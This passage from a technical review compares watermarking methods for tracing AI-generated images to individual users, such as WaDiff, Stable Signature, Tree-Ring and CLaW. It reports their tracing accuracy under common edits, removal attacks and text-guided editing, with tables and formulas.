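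Fernandez and colleagues ran almost the same test. They trained 1,000 image decoders with random 48-bit codes and generated 100 images with each. To simulate more users, they added codes that weren't embedded in any image, as Min and colleagues did later.

Unlike the WaDiff test, Stable Signature's included a threshold, set so that an image none of the users had generated had at most a one-in-a-million chance of matching any of them. This required 41 matching bits for a single user and 44 for 1,000 users. By the same calculation, 100,000 users require 46. Even with this threshold, Stable Signature traced 98% of unedited images among 100,000 users and never attributed an image to the wrong user.

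WaDiff reached 96.76% on Stable Diffusion for a registry of that size without using a threshold, while Fernandez and colleagues reached their figure under a much harder condition. The difference of about one percentage point means little, because they used a different diffusion model, trained on Meta's own data. They also checked the false-positive calculation for individual codes, using ten codes and 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. The measured rate followed the calculation closely, though the calculation slightly overestimated it for the rarest matches.

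Xiong and colleagues' message matrix, introduced in 2023, already removed the need to train an image decoder for each user. WOUAF, published by Changhoon Kim and colleagues in 2024, uses a small extra network to turn each user's code into adjustments to the image decoder's weights, so adding a user takes no further training. Min and colleagues tested neither method, though these two would have been the most informative comparisons on Stable Diffusion.

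## How well the mark survives edits and attempts to remove it

Other people may have shrunk, compressed or filtered a picture before it reaches the provider. Min and colleagues therefore repeated their tracing test after each of five common edits, and after three of them combined. The table gives tracing accuracy in per cent.

| Edit | Setting | Stable Diffusion, 10,000 users | Stable Diffusion, 100,000 users | Stable Diffusion, 1,000,000 users | ImageNet model, 1,000,000 users |
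|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 98.20 | 96.76 | 93.44 | 98.78 |
| Resizing | 30–80% of original width and height | 97.02 | 94.34 | 89.46 | 96.02 |
| Blur | Kernel size 20 | 97.14 | 94.12 | 87.40 | 82.42 |
| Colour change | Saturation, contrast or sharpness × 1.5 | 96.00 | 88.56 | 82.14 | 94.50 |
| Gaussian noise | σ = 0.1 | 88.52 | 81.14 | 72.50 | 76.26 |
| JPEG compression | Quality 50 | 93.48 | 87.66 | 80.30 | 77.88 |
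| Resizing, JPEG and colour change | Combined | 93.02 | 84.26 | 78.04 | 76.88 |
| Average of the six edits | | 94.19 | 88.34 | 81.64 | 83.99 |

Noise damaged the watermark most on both models. The combined edit, which did not include noise, did only slightly more damage than JPEG compression alone, so compression probably caused most of that damage.

The ImageNet model lost more than half of its lead over Stable Diffusion, and it fell behind after blurring. Image size may explain this, since a 20-pixel blur covers twice the share of an image's width at 256 pixels as at 512.

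When tracing used no threshold, an average of 18% of the edited Stable Diffusion images led to a false accusation in a pool of a million users. Requiring 43 or 44 matching bits would prevent most of these false accusations, but Min and colleagues do not report how many edited images would meet that requirement.

### Why detection holds up better than tracing

The area under the curve for detection stayed at 0.999 after every edit except noise on Stable Diffusion, where it was 0.997. Detection holds up because it needs only a rough match, whereas tracing requires the right code to match better than every other code in the registry.

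If an edit leaves 12 of the 48 bits wrong, the reading still matches the right code in 36 places. Fewer than one unmarked image in 2,000 would match a given code that well, so the mark is still easy to detect. But among a million random codes, about 360 would match the reading in at least 36 places by chance, and one of them would almost certainly be the closest match instead of the right code.

The area under the curve is also a poor guide to performance at strict thresholds. In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, the ring version scored 0.975 on edited Stable Diffusion images but detected only 69% of them at a 1% false positive rate.

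### The edits that the watermark reader has practised on

WaDiff's watermark reader was trained on all of these kinds of edit except resizing. Yet resizing did the least damage among a million users, which suggests that the reader can work on some edits that were not in its training. But resizing leaves everything in the same place relative to the frame, unlike cropping and rotation, which Min and colleagues did not test. They also did not test editors that redraw a picture from a written instruction.

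The researchers compared WaDiff with two versions of StegaStamp on the same edits. WaDiff clearly beat the version trained without edits in most cases. The version trained with edits did slightly better than WaDiff, but it damaged the images in ways people could easily see. That damage is probably the best argument in these experiments for using WaDiff over a post-hoc watermark.

But a post-hoc watermark can survive edits without such visible damage. In tests by Song and colleagues, RivaGAN changed the pixels very little and still traced 85.7% of edited Stable Diffusion 3.5 images among a million users. Their own method, CLaW, traced 96.5%. Both figures are averages over eight edits, including cropping, and a match had to pass a threshold to be accepted. WaDiff averaged 81.64% without a threshold. The models and most of the edits differed between the tests, but the JPEG quality was the same.

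Song and colleagues also tried reading CLaW's mark from 100 screenshots and 100 phone photographs of a screen. They recovered 99% of the bits from the screenshots and 84% from the photographs. At 84%, about 40 of the 48 bits are correct, too few to reliably identify one user among a million.

CLaW's reader was trained on cropped images. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise says that its marks resist strong cropping because the readers were trained on crops. A provider could presumably train WaDiff's reader on crops and rotations as well, with some loss of image quality or of accuracy on other edits.

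### Tree-Ring and Stable Signature

*WAVES* (2024), a benchmark for image watermarks, tested Tree-Ring, Stable Signature and StegaStamp, but not WaDiff, against the same 26 edits and attacks, most of them at several strengths. The table shows the share of marked images that each method detected, averaged over the strengths, with the detection threshold set for a 0.1% false positive rate.

| Edit | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
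|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 37.5% | 59.4% | 35.7% |
| Cropping and resizing | 33.2% | 99.5% | 54.0% |
| Blur | 56.3% | 0.0% | 41.4% |
| Noise | 98.0% | 87.0% | 100.0% |
| JPEG compression | 92.9% | 79.3% | 99.8% |
| Regeneration by a diffusion model | 61.2% | 0.1% | 94.3% |

Stable Signature's mark survived cropping almost perfectly but did not survive blurring. This failure seems to come from a gap in training, because adding blur and rotation to the training of its watermark reader improved resistance to both in the benchmark's experiments, with a marginal loss of image quality. The same edits also caused trouble in the benchmark's tracing tests, which used registries of up to a million users, and the marks became more vulnerable as the number of users grew.

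Tree-Ring's poor result for rotation is surprising, because a pattern of rings looks the same however it is rotated. Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* that the software has to turn the image into a latent and run inversion before it can read the rings, and rotating the image doesn't simply rotate the noise that comes out. In their tests, turning an image by five degrees moved the recovered pattern measurably away from the key. Tree-Ring still worked after rotation at a threshold allowing 1% false positives, so the stricter threshold in *WAVES* may partly explain its poor score there.

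Yeh and colleagues also derive a limit on how far an edit can move the recovered pattern. For edits that change the image by less than a certain amount,

$$\|w-\hat w'\|\;\le\;L_{\text{read}}\,(1+L_{\text{edit}})\,L_{\text{gen}}\,r$$

Here $w$ is the key, $\hat w'$ is the pattern recovered after the edit, and $r$ allows for the error that occurs even without an edit. Each $L$ is the largest factor by which reading, editing or generating an image can magnify a difference between two inputs. They show that these factors exceed 1 for both denoising and inversion, and conclude that researchers should abandon marks of this kind in favour of post-hoc ones.

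That conclusion is stronger than the mathematics supports. The formula gives a worst case, so it shows that a small edit could cause a large error, but not how often this happens.

Measurements by Song and colleagues are better evidence, at least for cropping. They tested six methods that mark the starting noise and read the mark by inversion, including RingID, Tree-Ring's successor. After they cropped Stable Diffusion 3.5 images at a ratio of 0.8 and resized them, all six methods scored below 0.03 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed marks and false alarms. One of the six, Gaussian Shading, scored 1.000 on each of the other seven edits.

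SERUM, which also marks the starting noise but reads the mark with trained networks, scored 0.92 after cropping. This suggests that the weakness comes mainly from reading by inversion. WaDiff avoids that problem because its reader works directly on pixels, although nobody has shown that the reader can handle crops.

### Deliberate removal

Min and colleagues also tried to remove the mark in two ways, by regenerating the marked image with another diffusion model and by writing a second mark over the first. They do not say whether the images came from Stable Diffusion or the ImageNet model.

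| Method and attack | 10,000 users | 100,000 users | 1,000,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaDiff, regenerated | 77.50% | 63.34% | 49.42% |
| StegaStamp, regenerated | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| WaDiff, second mark added | 97.96% | 95.66% | 91.48% |
| StegaStamp, second mark added | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Adding a second mark lowered WaDiff's tracing accuracy among a million users by about two percentage points for images from Stable Diffusion and about seven for those from the ImageNet model. Regeneration was much more damaging, but WaDiff still traced about half of the images among a million users. Min and colleagues attribute this robustness to building the mark into generation, which they think makes it less vulnerable to further denoising and harder to displace with a mark added afterwards.

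The experiment does not test that explanation, because the two methods may also differ in how their readers were trained. Min and colleagues do not state which version of StegaStamp they attacked. For their main comparison, they list 100 training epochs for StegaStamp, which matches the version trained without edits. They trained WaDiff's reader with edits for 300 epochs. Attacking the version of StegaStamp trained with edits would have been a fairer test.

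Other results count against the explanation. In *WAVES*, StegaStamp survived regeneration far better than Stable Signature, even though StegaStamp adds its mark after the image is generated and Stable Signature builds its mark into the image decoder. Song and colleagues found that regeneration left about 90% of RivaGAN's bits intact but made RingID's mark undetectable on FLUX.1. These studies used different regeneration strengths, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, building a mark into generation is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to survive.

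Tree-Ring is also vulnerable to small, carefully chosen changes to the image. Some attacks of this kind in *WAVES* cut its detection rate to about half, while Stable Signature and StegaStamp stayed above 99%. When the attackers tried to make the software identify a particular other user, it often identified a third user instead, so a failed attempt to frame one person could still lead to a false accusation against another.

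If the model leaks, someone can remove Stable Signature's mark by replacing the image decoder. Min and colleagues claim that WaDiff would resist attack after a leak, but they did not test this. Until someone does, a provider should not count on WaDiff's mark surviving one.

### Text-guided editing

A text-guided editor redraws a picture to follow an instruction such as "make the hair blond". This can replace the fine detail that carries a mark, even when most of the picture looks unchanged.

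In *TRACEMARK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether user codes survive instruction-based editing. They gave 100 users well-separated codes and applied 90 editing instructions to pictures of faces, dogs and birds. RoSteALS, a post-hoc watermark, led to the right user for 97.5% of images edited with InstructPix2Pix but only 24.9% of those edited with SDXL-Turbo. VINE-R, another post-hoc watermark, led to the right user for 52.9% of images edited with InstructPix2Pix and 92.2% of those edited with SDXL-Turbo.

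The two editors changed the pictures by nearly the same amount, so the size of the edit does not explain the reversal. Wu and colleagues suggest that compatibility between watermark and editor matters, because each watermark built on a generative model did better with the editor related to that model. TrustMark, which is not built on a generative model, did poorly with both.

WaDiff was not in the test, and its result is hard to predict. Its decoder was trained only on ordinary edits, but Stable Diffusion's own denoiser adds the mark, so the mark might survive better in editing models from the same family.

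Wu and colleagues estimate how much damage a code can take with a formula from information theory:

$$M=k\,[1-H_2(p)]-\log_2 N,\qquad H_2(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $k$ is the length of the code in bits, $p$ the share of bits read wrongly and $N$ the number of users. The first term estimates how much information the damaged code still carries, and $\log_2 N$ is the amount needed to identify one user. If $M$ is negative, the code carries too little information to do so. For WaDiff's 48-bit code, $M$ reaches zero when about 29% of the bits are wrong with 100 users, but when only 14% are wrong with a million. A mark that survives editing in a test with 100 users may therefore fail to identify users for a large provider.

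Wu and colleagues' own method runs the editor during training and adjusts both the encoder and the detector when the edited image is traced to the wrong user. In a controlled comparison on three editing tasks, this raised accuracy after InstructPix2Pix edits from 42% to 92%. Separately trained models averaged 87.5% accuracy among 500 users on four face-editing tasks.

These results have major limits. Each instruction and type of picture needs its own model, and the test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures. With ChordEdit, an editor not used in training, tracing accuracy among 100 users was between 23% and 43%.

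In a smaller test with ChordEdit and two settings of another editor, increasing the image size from 256 to 512 pixels also raised VINE-R's average accuracy from 6% to 99.7%. A provider would therefore need to test WaDiff at the image size its users share.

Retraining only the watermark reader may not be enough. In *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) edited marked images with the newer FLUX.1 Kontext and then detected three existing watermarks in only 16% to 75% of them, at a 1% false positive rate. Fine-tuning the reader on up to 3,200 edited images did not recover the lost marks. Fine-tuning the editor to preserve the marks raised detection to at least 97.8%, but this works only if whoever runs the editor cooperates.
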